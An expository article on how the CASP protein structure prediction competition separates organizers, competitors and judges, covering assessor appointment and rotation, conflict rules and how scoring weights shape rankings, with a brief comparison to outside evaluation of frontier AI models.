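# Separating organizers, competitors and judges: how CASP does it and whether frontier AI evaluation can copy it

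## Who does what in a blind scientific competition

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a scientific competition that tests how well computer programs can predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. It has run every two years since 1994. A small group of scientists organizes it, research groups and companies from around the world compete, and outside experts judge the entries and publish their analysis. The arrangement now interests some people outside biology because the companies that build advanced AI systems face a similar question about who should test their products.

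A protein is a long chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, so biologists and drug designers want to know it. Laboratories can measure it, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, but the work is slow and sometimes fails. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is far easier to obtain. Protein structure prediction is the attempt to calculate the shape from the sequence. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) is about the "protein folding problem", the question of how a one-dimensional string of molecules folds into the right three-dimensional shape. The problem resisted solution for half a century.

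By the early 1990s many groups had written programs to predict protein structure, and the biologists who used them had begun to worry that the developers' claims were over-optimistic. Gu and Bourne, in *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction*, trace CASP partly to this worry. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), who ran the competition, recall in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that peer review was not always working as it should, that nobody was testing methods objectively, and that misleading claims were therefore published much more often than in most other disciplines. They give no figures, and they had an interest in showing that their competition was needed. Still, a developer could mislead users without cheating, by adjusting a program on structures that were already public until it got them right. A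 score obtained this way is a poor guide to how the program will do on the next protein.

John Moult, who founded CASP and still chairs it, proposed to remedy this by having everyone predict structures that nobody had published yet. According to CASP, the first round, in 1994, had 33 proteins, 35 competing groups and a little over 100 predictions, with three independent teams of judges and a meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California that December. By the seventh round, in 2006, 253 groups took part. Moult and colleagues thought by then that misleading claims had become less common but were far from gone. More have appeared since. In its description of the 2026 round, CASP (2026) mentions claims that deep learning had solved the prediction of RNA and DNA structures, but reports that in the 2024 round such methods were usually no better than the classical ones.

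CASP's standard score for proteins is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the backbone of a predicted protein matches the experimental one. A program lays one structure over the other, finds what percentage of the alpha carbons (one in each amino acid) lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages.

In 2020 AlphaFold2, a deep learning system from Google DeepMind, raised these scores sharply. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the median GDT_TS of the best models for single proteins passed 90 that year and has barely moved since, probably because the experiments are not accurate enough to show further gains. The organizers have responded by making the test harder. CASP17, the 2026 round, concentrates on areas where the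 programs still do badly, such as antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and molecules that take more than one shape. The CASP call for targets includes a rule of thumb for laboratories that a molecule is probably too easy if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, can already model it well.

### One round, from the call for targets to the conference

A target is a molecule whose structure competitors must predict before the experimental answer is public. For CASP17, the organizers asked laboratories to offer molecules whose structures they had just solved or were about to solve. Laboratories could offer targets until 10 July 2026 through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when they deposited a structure in the Protein Data Bank. The Protein Data Bank is the public archive of such structures, and it can hold an entry back from release. Groups could register to compete from 31 March,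 and the first targets were due out in the week of 27 April.

For each target, competitors received the sequence and some supporting information, but not the structure. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, groups that used human judgment had about two weeks per target, while fully automatic programs, which CASP calls servers, usually had 72 hours. A team could normally submit up to five models of each structure.

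CASP released molecules made of several chains twice. It first withheld the number of copies of each chain, because a working biologist may not know it either, and then included it in the second release. Three days later, CASP planned to give everyone a large set of AlphaFold models, generated by the MassiveFold team, to use as they liked. People who estimate the accuracy of other groups' models then had two days to submit their estimates.

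The organizers had planned to end the season on 31 August and announced its end on 11 September. Laboratories had to submit their experimental results by 1 September. Many results arrive earlier, and scoring starts during the season, so CASP may already have the answer to one target while groups are still working on another. Judging was scheduled to last from August to October. Meanwhile, competitors had to write abstracts describing their methods, or the judges would not recognize their work and they could not give a talk at the conference.

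CASP had promised to post the results on its website on 29 November, the day before the conference opened in Rome. On the opening day, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes. Their source was the supercomputing center, so this was a competitor's account of its own success. Readers could compare it with the scores on the website, but they usually wait much longer for the judges' full analysis. The journal issue on the 2024 round, for example, is dated January 2026.

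In that 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups from 22 countries used 200 methods and sent in over 128,000 submissions, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The judges assessed results for 101 targets, which came from 56 laboratories in 15 countries. (CASP's website puts the number of targets above 150, presumably on a different count.) For CASP17, a running tally by CASP showed 269 registered groups, including 195 expert groups and 74 servers. Of the 269, 186 had sent in a total of 25,945 submissions. The organizers had by then released 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and 5 that mixed proteins with RNA or DNA. RNA targets thus outnumbered protein targets, a marked shift in emphasis for a competition that began with proteins alone. The tally was not final, so it cannot show whether the competition has shrunk.

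### The people and their powers

Five organizers run CASP17: the two founders, Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis, together with Andriy Kryshtafovych, Torsten Schwede and Maya Topf. They collect the targets, set the rules, decide which targets go to everybody and which to servers only, and appoint the judges. They also control repeat entries, since the same people might enter several times under different names to get more chances at a high rank. CASP's *Registration Instructions* require a group that wants extra entries to explain why, and the organizers reserve the right to disqualify those entries later if the methods turn out not to differ. By CASP's principle, the organizers do not have the main say on which entries were good. They write an overview of each round, but they acknowledge that the one for CASP16 draws heavily on the judges' work.

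Predictors are the research groups or companies that compete. Anyone may register. Predictors may use any method within the deadlines, but a server must work without human help. They may not approach the judges directly and must send any questions to a central address. They have also had some influence over the rules. Moult and colleagues describe a predictors' meeting at each conference, with votes on major policy changes.

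CASP's judges, called assessors, are outside experts. Each assessor is responsible for one category of one round and may be a single scientist or a team spread over several institutions. The Prediction Center supplies standard scores, and assessors can add their own measures. CASP asks that someone also apply the previous round's criteria where possible, so that readers can see how a change of measure affected the results. Assessors may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge, but the rule as worded would let someone who judges RNA models enter the protein category.

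CASP depends on the laboratories that supply its targets, which have provided about 1,300 over the first sixteen rounds. It mainly asks them not to reveal the structure in a paper, preprint, conference material or public database entry until the modeling is over. In return, CASP invites them to co-author papers in the special journal issue. Most of the laboratories are academic, but the drug companies Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia supplied data for CASP16.

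The Prediction Center at the University of California, Davis, sends out the targets, collects the models, computes the standard scores, keeps the unpublished structures secure and maintains the website. In the seventh round, it gave every accepted submission an accession number as proof that a particular group had made that prediction. Fidelis and Kryshtafovych work at the same university, so in practice the Center and the organizers overlap.

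We can see how any blind scientific competition divides power by asking who picks the questions, who holds the answers, who competes, who judges, who publishes and who pays. For CASP, most of this is clear from the roles. Its money comes mainly from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health, although the forum user boboviz (2025) relayed a report by the news outlet STAT that Google DeepMind would add a one-time gift to cover about twelve months.

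| Question | CASP's answer |
|---|---|
| Who picks the questions? | Laboratories offer targets; the organizers set the categories and decide who gets which target |
| Who holds the answers? | The laboratory that solved the structure, then the Prediction Center and the assessors |
| Who competes? | Any registered group, except assessors in the part they judge |
| Who judges? | Outside assessors, who start from the Prediction Center's standard scores |
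| Who publishes? | The Prediction Center posts models and scores; the assessors write journal papers |
| Who pays? | Mainly a US government health institute, with a reported one-time gift from Google DeepMind |

### Two kinds of secrecy, and why outsiders judge

CASP withholds different information from predictors and assessors. Predictors submit their models without knowing the answers. This blind testing protects against programs that do well only on structures their developers have already seen. CASP also masks the predictors' identities until the assessors have finished ranking the models, which guards against favoritism, grudges and deference to famous laboratories.

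Keeping the structures secret and hiding predictors' names from the judges are separate protections, and either can fail while the other holds. In its seventh round, CASP released 104 sequences, and laboratories provided structures for 102 of them. CASP cancelled four of those targets because information about their structures got out too early, and the assessors removed three more because the experimental structures were poor, which left 95. Hiding the predictors' names would not have saved the four cancelled targets. Conversely, a test could be perfectly blind even if the judges knew every name, but readers would have to trust the judges to be fair. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, name rigorous blind testing and evaluation by independent assessors as the core components of CASP. They do not include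 masking names, although Moult and colleagues had described it as standing practice.

CASP's organizers have had outsiders grade the models since the first round, though they could have hidden the competitors' names from themselves and done the grading. Moult and colleagues give two reasons: outside assessors bring new ideas about how to measure success, and their presence ensures that "organizer biases are not imposed on the outcome". Moult and colleagues state the second reason as a principle and mention no case in which an organizer's bias did damage. But the worry is reasonable, because the organizers already choose the categories, recruit the laboratories and approve the standard scores. If they also graded the models, a preference for one kind of method could affect every stage of the competition, and nobody else would have the standing to correct it.

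Tests of AI raise similar worries. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems, and for a tendency to deceive or disobey users. Outside evaluators are separate organizations that test a model or review the developer's safety claims. They include government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits like METR, and private firms. In CASP's terms, the developer is a predictor. The outside evaluator has no exact counterpart because it often writes the questions, runs the test and judges the answers, jobs that CASP divides between its organizers and assessors.

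## How CASP chooses and changes its assessors

CASP's competitors once helped choose their judges. The organizers' report on the fifth round, in 2002, describes panels of about ten veteran predictors for each category, which CASP had introduced in the third round and which took part in selecting the assessors. At the predictors' meeting, competitors also voted on policy and on the team that would organize the next round.

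This made some sense in a small field, where experienced predictors knew which scientists could judge a difficult structure, but it also gave them a chance to favor a judge who liked their kind of method. The panels are missing from the organizers' later accounts. Moult and colleagues give the same list of the parts of CASP's management for the 2006 and 2008 rounds, and it includes neither a selection panel nor a vote on the organizers. CASP may have abolished the panels by then, or the organizers may just have stopped mentioning them.

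### Appointment today

The organizers now appoint the assessors. CASP publishes the assessors' names and institutions, but its description of the 2026 round mentions no application, vote or list of qualifications.

The choice of assessors depends on the choice of categories. Before the 2022 round, the organizers consulted their scientific advisory board and surveyed the people who build models. They dropped three categories, including refinement, in which predictors try to improve a model that is already roughly right. They added four, including RNA, which required judges with expertise in the subject. Rhiju Das of Stanford University and Eric Westhof of the University of Strasbourg had worked with the organizers to bring RNA into CASP, and both judged RNA models in 2024. Westhof had started RNA-Puzzles, a blind competition for RNA structures, in 2010. In a specialty this small, the people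 who propose a category may be the best qualified to judge it.

The organizers then have to find someone willing. In 2024, five teams had about three months to evaluate all the submissions. The Protein Structure Prediction Center said the three assessors of the 2004 round had "kindly agreed" to serve.

The organizers sometimes leave a category without an assessor. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP12* page, the 2016 round had five assessors but none for the most accurate protein models or for predictors' estimates of accuracy. CASP evaluated both with its standard measures. The organizers had seen only small gains in recent rounds for proteins that predictors could model on a known relative, so they and the Prediction Center's staff analyzed those results themselves. The 2016 results nevertheless showed interesting improvements. In 2018 the organizers appointed an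 outside assessor, Randy Read of the University of Cambridge, for the most accurate models.

The 2010 round had gone further in this direction. Its three assessors covered the main categories, and the organizers joined them in evaluating the rest, such as predictions of which amino acids touch each other and where other molecules bind. CASP normally has outside judges, but it has not guaranteed one for every category.

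The organizers are also free to appoint people they know well. Torsten Schwede, one of the five organizers, works at the University of Basel. Rosalba Lepore, an assessor in 2018, also worked there, and Janani Durairaj, who is judging models of proteins bound to small molecules in 2026, works there now. A workshop announcement on the Protein Structure Prediction Center's website lists Durairaj as a co-organizer with Schwede and John Moult. These ties are not evidence of unfair judging, and shared employers are hard to avoid when few people have the right skills. But CASP's current rule covers only assessors' independence from the competitors, not their independence from the organizers.

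### The rule against competing

In 2004, CASP assessors could not compete in any part of the experiment or be directly involved in organizing it. Both bans were still in force in 2010, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP9 Experiment* page. By 2016, CASP had narrowed the ban on competing to "the relevant parts of the experiment" but kept the ban on organizing.

The ban on organizing was gone two years later. On the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP13* page, the rule is that assessors "cannot they take part in the relevant parts" as predictors. The stray "they" looks like a leftover from the longer sentence. CASP has since corrected the grammar but not restored the ban, and the 2026 rule is the same in substance.

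CASP gives no reason for either change, but the growth in categories probably helps explain the first. CASP had three categories in 1994 and eight in 2016, and under the old rule a scientist who judged one of the eight could not have competed in the other seven. Many of the people who understand these methods well enough to judge them also develop them, so with a total ban CASP would have lost either some good judges or some good competitors.

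Under the narrower rule, however, two scientists could each judge a category in which the other competes, giving each a reason to be lenient, or at least to expect leniency. Masking the predictors' names should help, provided the assessors cannot guess whose models they are judging.

CASP also does not define "relevant", so it is unclear whether an RNA assessor may submit models of targets that combine protein with RNA. The rule does not mention the assessor's students or close collaborators either.

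Since the ban on organizing ended, some assessors have also sat on CASP's scientific advisory board. None of the assessors in 2010 or 2016 did. In 2018 Chaok Seok of Seoul National University was on the board and judged accuracy estimates. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP14* page lists both Seok and Nick Grishin of the University of Texas as advisers and assessors in 2020. Grishin held both roles again in 2024. An adviser may not count as "directly" involved in organizing, so the old rule might have allowed this too. In 2026 no assessor is on the board.

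The strict rule did not keep the roles fully apart while it was in force either. Alfonso Valencia, who worked in Madrid, was one of the three assessors in 2004. Graña, Baker and colleagues' *CASP6 Assessment of Contact Prediction*, which covers a minor category that year, lists him as an author along with several people from outside his laboratory. They include Burkhard Rost, who was then a CASP organizer, and David Baker, whose laboratory at the University of Washington develops prediction methods. The author list does not show who scored which models, so it would be wrong to conclude that anyone graded their own work.

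### How often the assessors change

CASP customarily replaces most of its assessors from one round to the next, but its published rules for 2026 don't limit how many rounds an assessor can serve or require a break between rounds.

Turnover can be counted for nine of the seventeen rounds: 1994, 2004, 2006, 2010, 2016, 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2026. In those rounds CASP named 39 people as assessors or leaders of assessment teams. Eight of them served in more than one of the nine rounds, and another three served in one of the nine and also in 2008 or 2014. At least 11 of the 39, or 28 percent, therefore served more than once. The true figure may be higher, because others among the 39 may also have served in the remaining rounds.

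It is less common for assessors to return in the very next round. The nine rounds include four consecutive pairs (2004 and 2006, 2016 and 2018, 2018 and 2020, 2024 and 2026). Of the 30 assessors in the later rounds of these pairs, only five had served two years before.

The table lists the 11 who came back and Anna Tramontano of the University of Rome, who judged in two rounds outside the nine. Some may have served in further rounds.

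| Assessor | Rounds judged, at least |
|---|---|
| Nick Grishin | 2002, 2010, 2014, 2020, 2024 |
| Gaetano Montelione | 2012, 2018, 2024, 2026 |
| Alfonso Valencia | 2004, 2006, 2020 |
| Randy Read | 2006, 2018, 2024 |
| Anna Tramontano | 2000, 2002 |
| Roland Dunbrack | 2004, 2014 |
| Torsten Schwede | 2006, 2010 |
| Michael Tress | 2006, 2008 |
| Ken Dill | 2008, 2010 |
| Matteo Dal Peraro | 2016, 2018 |
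| Chaok Seok | 2018, 2020 |
| Eric Westhof | 2024, 2026 |

Grishin has judged in at least five rounds spread over 22 years. A two-term limit, for example, would have excluded him from the last three. A returning assessor's job can also change considerably. In 2010 he judged models of proteins with no known relative to copy from. In 2024, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP16* page, he and his Texas colleague Qian Cong judged both single proteins and protein complexes.

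Other assessors have also changed subjects. Valencia judged models based on related proteins of known structure in 2004, predictions of protein function in 2006 and predicted contacts in 2020. Read moved from judging high-accuracy models to judging accuracy estimates.

Assessors who serve in consecutive rounds, however, have usually judged the same category again. Dal Peraro twice judged the overall shapes of hard proteins, Seok twice judged accuracy estimates, and Dill twice judged refinement. Montelione led the assessment of ensembles (sets of shapes that one molecule can take) in 2024 and is doing so again this year, and Westhof is judging RNA for the second time in a row. If rotation matters because judges and competitors grow too familiar with each other, these repeat appointments are the ones to worry about. Das did leave the RNA team, though, and Marta Szachniuk and Maciej Antczak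 of Poznan University of Technology joined Westhof.

Counting individual assessors can also hide continuity within a research group. Osvaldo Graña and Michael Tress worked with Valencia in Madrid and co-wrote the 2004 paper on contacts with him. In 2006 Valencia judged predictions of function, and Tress judged predictions of the boundaries of domains, the compact units within a protein. In 2008 Graña and Tress co-wrote the assessment of domains and contacts. Members of the group therefore assessed three rounds in a row, though no one person was a named assessor in all three.

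CASP rotates its assessors, but the organizers who appoint them have barely changed. Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis have been organizers since 1994, and all five organizers of the 2026 round were already in place in 2018. A few former assessors have become organizers, including Tramontano by 2004 and Schwede by 2016.

### What rotation is good for

CASP's organizers defend outside judging at some length, but they say little about why the judges should change each time. Readers have to infer the reasons for rotation from what the organizers say about assessors in general.

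One likely benefit of changing the judge every two years is protection against favoritism. A permanent judge would have years to develop friends, rivals and favorite methods, and predictors would have more reason to seek the judge's favor. They could also learn the judge's tastes and build models to suit them. Masking predictors' names helps prevent favoritism within a round, but it cannot stop a judge from having a lasting preference for one style of model.

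No one knows how much rotating assessors adds to masking. Moult and colleagues do not compare new assessors with returning ones in their reports on the 2006 and 2008 rounds. The comparison would be difficult anyway, because if a returning assessor ranked the same group first twice, the group might have been the best both times.

Even in principle, rotating assessors could have only a limited effect here. Predictors know the standard scores in advance, so they can tune their programs to GDT_TS whoever is judging. The pool of assessors is also small, so a competitor who falls out with one may well face the same person again.

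The other benefits of rotation are less speculative. It spreads the work, which has grown greatly since the first round. By 2008 predictors were sending in 80,560 models and other predictions, and few scientists could put their own research aside every second year to help assess them. New assessors also bring the fresh ideas the organizers hope for. In 2006 all three main assessors introduced a new test or a new way of looking at the results.

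### The cost, and how CASP limits it

New ideas about assessment make it harder to compare one round with the next. In 2006 the assessor Neil Clarke changed the criteria for judging predictions of which amino acids touch. Moult and colleagues acknowledge that the change affected how useful the methods appeared to be. A reader comparing the 2006 results with those of 2004 could have mistaken the effect of the new criteria for a change in the programs.

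For years CASP dealt with this mainly by asking assessors to keep their criteria close to the previous round's. In 2004 it wanted the numerical criteria to be "very similar", and assessors might get permission to add some of their own. In 2010 and 2016 it was a little looser, asking for criteria as similar as possible but welcoming additional measures. Since 2018 CASP has also promised to evaluate the results by the previous round's criteria where possible. This is a better solution, because assessors can try something new while the results stay comparable with earlier rounds. CASP can't do this for a new category, such as immune complexes in 2026, because there is no previous score to repeat.

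Assessors also tend to keep using good measures that their predecessors introduced. As an assessor in 2010, Schwede introduced LDDT, which checks whether atoms in the model are the right distance from their neighbors. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Assessment of high accuracy modeling in CASP13*, assessments in each of the next three rounds used it too. The Center's *Discussion* of scores for hard proteins names Montelione, Grishin and Dunbrack among the assessors who did so. A new assessor can therefore start with measures that earlier ones have tried out.

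Assessors can pass on a scoring formula more easily than they can pass on experience. In the 2006 and 2008 rounds, assessors of proteins with no usable relative found that they could use GDT_TS to make a shortlist, but had to look at the models themselves to reach a final ranking. A new assessor has to learn this skill quickly. To help with this, CASP held a planning meeting in each of those years for the new assessment teams and the previous assessors. The 2006 meeting took place in New York in May, around the start of the prediction season, and the 2008 meeting in Madrid in April. After the season, the new assessors met again to present their results to each other and to the organizers, so they could catch a newcomer's mistake before the public conference.

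Some former assessors have also stayed on as advisers. Dunbrack and B.K. Lee, who both judged in 2004, were on the advisory board in 2010. Other assessors have compared their results with the previous round's themselves. In *Analysis and Assessment of Comparative Modeling Predictions in CASP4* (2001), Tramontano's team did this for models based on known relatives, using the results from 1998.

Assessors get their most constant help from the Prediction Center. Besides supplying the standard scores, its staff sometimes work on the assessments. In 2014, Grishin's team judged models built with extra information about contacts. *Assessment of CASP11 contact-assisted predictions*, the resulting paper, was written by Kinch, Li and colleagues, including Andriy Kryshtafovych, who works at the Center and is one of CASP's organizers. For an assessor with three months to finish, a co-author who knows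 the data and the software must be a great help. But the more an assessor relies on such help, the less independent the assessment is.

The same tension affects any account of progress over time. Each assessor knows one round well, while the organizers have seen them all and write most of the papers that compare rounds. In 2008 the organizers also took over the routine analysis with standard measures, which had previously appeared in the assessors' papers. Moult and colleagues explained that the methods had become stable enough for this and that assessors would still interpret the numbers. Using those measures, the organizers detected no progress since 2006 in either of the two main protein categories.

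## What the assessors decide and what limits their discretion

The Prediction Center has taken over more of the assessors' routine work since 2008. In 2022, CASP tried out three new categories, including RNA, and the assessors for those categories chose and ran their own scoring software. In 2024, the Center ran these calculations for them, following their recommendations (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025, *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*). The Center also cut its list of measures from more than 30 to 20, dropping those that were too coarse for today's models or that assessors rarely used.

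Assessors can still ask for more scores. In 2024 the RNA assessors wanted two variants of the standard ones, and the Center added both. Even with all the scores computed, someone has to decide whether the experimental result is good enough to grade predictions against, and which scores should count most.

### Which targets count

Assessors can cancel a target if the experimental structure is poor, as they did three times in 2006. Without this power, CASP would have marked predictors down for disagreeing with a bad measurement. The power is awkward, though, because when the models and the experiment disagree, the assessor has to decide which is wrong.

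This has become harder as the programs have improved. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who judged predictions of single proteins in the 2024 round, report in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that models agreed better with structures measured at higher resolution. Some low scores may therefore reflect imprecise measurements rather than poor predictions. In one target, a protein from a turkey virus, predictors often modeled a flexible loop as a helix. That would normally count as a mistake, but the assessors suspect that the loop sometimes forms a helix, and confirming this would take another experiment.

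Assessors also leave out targets that would be a poor test. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, who assessed RNA and DNA predictions in the same round, excluded eight complexes from their ranking for single molecules because the RNA or DNA was very simple or the surrounding proteins largely held it in place (*Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, 2025). They also ignored one entry from the group GeneSilico, which had disclosed having experimental data on the target.

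Assessors also decide whether to grade a protein whole or in parts. Many proteins consist of compact units joined by a flexible link. A model that gets every unit right but bends the link the wrong way will have a low GDT_TS for the whole protein but high scores for the separate units. Yuan and colleagues graded units together only if most groups could predict how the units were arranged. In the main phase of the 2024 round, this turned 42 targets into 74 units for grading.

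### What the assessors of 2006 added

Moult and colleagues point to the 2006 round as evidence that outside assessors bring new ideas. Randy Read, who judged the most accurate models, introduced a test of whether they could help crystallographers determine structures. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction but loses the phase of the waves, which is needed to calculate the structure. Crystallographers often get around this by starting from a known structure that resembles theirs, a technique called molecular replacement. Read tested whether predicted models were good enough to use instead. GDT_TS measures how close a model is to the experimental structure, but not whether a laboratory could use it. In 2024 a measure of usefulness for molecular replacement still made up one-sixth of the score for single proteins.

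Torsten Schwede judged models of proteins that have a template, a related protein of known structure that predictors can build on. He added a score for how well a model reproduces the protein's hydrogen bonds, which help hold its shape. He also compared the models with what a predictor could have learned from the single best template, and many turned out to be better than people had realized.

Neil Clarke judged the proteins without templates, for which assessors used GDT_TS only to make a shortlist. Clarke compared ranking by eye with ranking by GDT_TS, showed where the two differed, and worked out how many of the high-scoring models an assessor needs to look at. This gave later assessors some idea of how far to trust GDT_TS.

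In 2010, Nick Grishin's team devised a score to imitate experts' visual judgment by comparing the lengths, positions and angles of a protein's helices and strands. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, its results were close to the experts'. The assessors of hard proteins in 2016 used this score and five others to choose models to examine. They also grouped similar models so that they had fewer to inspect.

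Assessors also have some say over who speaks at the conference. In 2006 they chose the speakers for a day of talks by the more successful teams. CASP had set aside a day for promising methods at the previous conference, but did not repeat it because few people thought it had worked. One predictor complained about "talks about things that don't work". Groups with good ideas but bad scores therefore had less chance to speak.

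### How a ranking can turn on the weights

Raw scores from an easy target and a hard one are not comparable, so CASP usually converts them to z-scores. A z-score is how many standard deviations a model's score is above or below the average for that target, and 2 is very good. The assessors then weight the z-scores for each measure and add them up.

Suppose that group A has a z-score of 2.0 for overall shape and 0.5 for local detail, while group B has 1.0 and 1.6. If both measures count equally, B wins:

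- A: 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25
- B: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.30

If overall shape gets a weight of 0.6 and local detail 0.4, A wins:

- A: 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.40
- B: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.24

One group takes the lead from the other when the weight on overall shape reaches about 0.52, even though neither group's predictions have changed. The assessor can't determine from facts about proteins whether a weight of 0.50 or 0.55 is correct.

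Besides choosing weights, assessors decide how heavily to penalize a failed prediction. Krzysztof Fidelis, writing on the Protein Structure Prediction Center's forum in 2018, counted both among "several subjective choices". He gave the example of a method that scores 1 on four targets and −4 on the fifth, so that it averages 0 even though it usually does well. To limit the effect of such failures, assessors raise any score below a chosen floor to that floor, and past assessors have used both −2 and 0. The method averages 0.4 with a floor of −2 and 0.8 with a floor of 0, so a rival that scored 0.5 on every target would rank above it with the first floor but below it with the second.

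Assessors also have to choose between adding up a group's scores and averaging them. Adding favors groups that attempt more targets. In CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis*, the official table for 2024, the group Vfold ranks first by total but third by average. Based on the table's figures, the two groups with better averages entered at most 20 targets each, while Vfold entered 32.

These rules differed between categories even within the 2024 round. KiharaLab competed in both complexes and RNA, and its paper *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* (2025) describes both rankings, which makes the rules easy to compare.

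| Category in 2024 | Which of a group's models counted | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | The best | −2 |
| Protein complexes | The one the group put first | −2 |
| RNA | The best of five | 0 |

KiharaLab came first for complexes and third for single RNA molecules. The rule for complexes tested whether a group could pick its own best model, but the RNA rule did not. Kretsch and colleagues were lenient because RNA can take more than one shape and the predictions were not yet very accurate.

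Predictors have reason to argue about such choices. In their 2003 report on the fifth round, the organizers admitted that disputes over ranking threatened CASP's future. CASP still ranks groups, but it has several ways to check how much a result depends on the assessor.

### Checking a ranking

One check on the assessors' discretion is to rank the groups again by other criteria, including those of earlier rounds. The assessors of hard proteins in 2016 used GDT_TS for the official ranking and showed that the same groups came out on top by other measures. Yuan and colleagues used a more complicated formula in 2024, with nine measures weighted at 1/6, 1/8 or 1/16. They based the weights partly on precedent and partly on their own judgment. When they set the weight of a measure to zero, the ranking hardly changed, because most of the measures are correlated.

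The exception was MolProbity, which checks whether a structure is physically plausible, for example whether atoms are too close together. A model can be plausible and wrong, so this score has little to do with the others. Yuan and colleagues found that giving it a higher weight would have changed the ranking significantly. The winning groups often scored poorly on it. The assessors kept its weight at 1/16 so that it would not dominate, as their predecessors had done in 2022. Some evidence supported this choice, since the experimental structures scored no better on MolProbity than the best models did. Still, another assessor could reasonably have given more weight to physical plausibility and ranked a different group first. Rerunning the ranking with different weights is most reassuring when the measures agree, but the choice of weights also matters least in that case.

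To test for significance, Yuan and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the real targets, allowing repeats, and compared every pair of groups on each sample. If one group beats another in nearly all the samples, its lead probably does not depend on a few lucky targets. Three groups, all from the Yang lab, came out significantly ahead of the rest. But every sample is scored with the same formula, so the test cannot show whether the formula was a good one.

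Other people can also object before the results are final, at the assessors' meeting after the season and in peer review. In 2018 CASP also opened its measures to discussion on its forum. One user warned against TM-align, a program that looks for the best match between two structures without regard to which amino acid is which. The user explained that if a model had every amino acid one place out of position, the program could slide it back and give it 0.9 out of 1, though the model was completely wrong. In 2024 Kretsch and colleagues ranked RNA models with the version of the score that keeps the positions fixed. They used the looser version elsewhere in their analysis, for example to check whether the best prediction was closer to the target than the best template was.

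The reviewers sometimes have ties to the work. Andriy Kryshtafovych, an organizer, co-authored both the protein and RNA assessments. Three members of the protein team, including Qian Cong, who helped lead it, also co-authored the RNA paper.

### Two teams judge the same RNA models

CASP's most direct check on an assessor is to have someone else assess the same models. It has done this for RNA since the category began. In 2022, one of the two teams came from Eric Westhof's RNA-Puzzles, and CASP recruited the other. The teams evaluated the models separately but published together, in Das, Kretsch and colleagues' *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* (2023). In 2024, Westhof's team and the team of Rhiju Das and Rachael Kretsch wrote separate papers.

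The two teams began with different ideas of what makes a good model. Das and Kretsch's team wanted measures that would work for any kind of molecule, to compare RNA with DNA and protein. It gave weights of 0.3 each to GDT_TS and TM-score, which both measure overall shape, and 0.4 to lDDT, which measures local detail. It left out INF, which the RNA-Puzzles team had long used to measure how well a model reproduces the contacts between the bases, the chemical letters of RNA. Kretsch and colleagues explain that INF would not suit contacts between RNA and protein, and that it correlates strongly with lDDT.

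Westhof, Miao and Bu (2024) took nearly the opposite view in their slides, *CASP16 RNA-Puzzles Assessments*. They argued that no single score is comprehensive and that overall shape can be deceptive, because a model may have the right outline but miss the contacts that explain what the molecule does. They said INF was the only score that assessed base pairing. In later slides, *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, Miao and Westhof (2026) added that the scores correlate only partly, so models with similar overall scores can have very different contacts.

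Despite this, the teams agreed on much. Both found results were poor when predictors had no template. In Kretsch and colleagues' analysis, predictors got the rough shape right for 21 of 36 targets, and only two of the 21 lacked a template. Both teams thought human expertise still helped. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the assessors found that models got most standard base pairs right but did very badly on the non-standard ones, which often hold the more complicated parts of an RNA molecule together.

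They differed on whether anyone had won. Kretsch and colleagues wrote that Vfold "unambiguously performed the best", and it still ranked first when they used other scoring methods. Westhof and colleagues wrote that no single prediction method stood out yet. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is about one group in one round and the second is about methods in general. Vfold could also be clearly ahead of its rivals without being very good.

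The choice of measure may explain the rest. When Kretsch and colleagues looked at base pairs separately, they found that many groups did about equally well. A team would therefore see a clear winner in these data if it cared most about overall shape, but not if it cared most about base pairs. CASP's official table uses the Das and Kretsch formula, which ranks Vfold first.

The laboratories that had solved the structures gave a third opinion in *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers* (2025). They found that the predictions were often inaccurate in the parts of the molecule most important to its function, which supports Westhof's warning about overall shape. Kretsch was also the first author of this paper, so it was not an entirely separate assessment.

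### Complexes and CAPRI

CASP assesses predictions of protein complexes jointly with another competition, the Critical Assessment of PRedicted Interactions (CAPRI), which tests predictions of how molecules fit together. The two competitions share targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that this arrangement provides two independent views.

CAPRI sorts models into fixed quality classes based only on how closely they match the experimental structure, so a reader can tell whether the best group's model was good. A z-score doesn't show this because it depends on the other entries. A fairly good model gets a high z-score if all the others failed.

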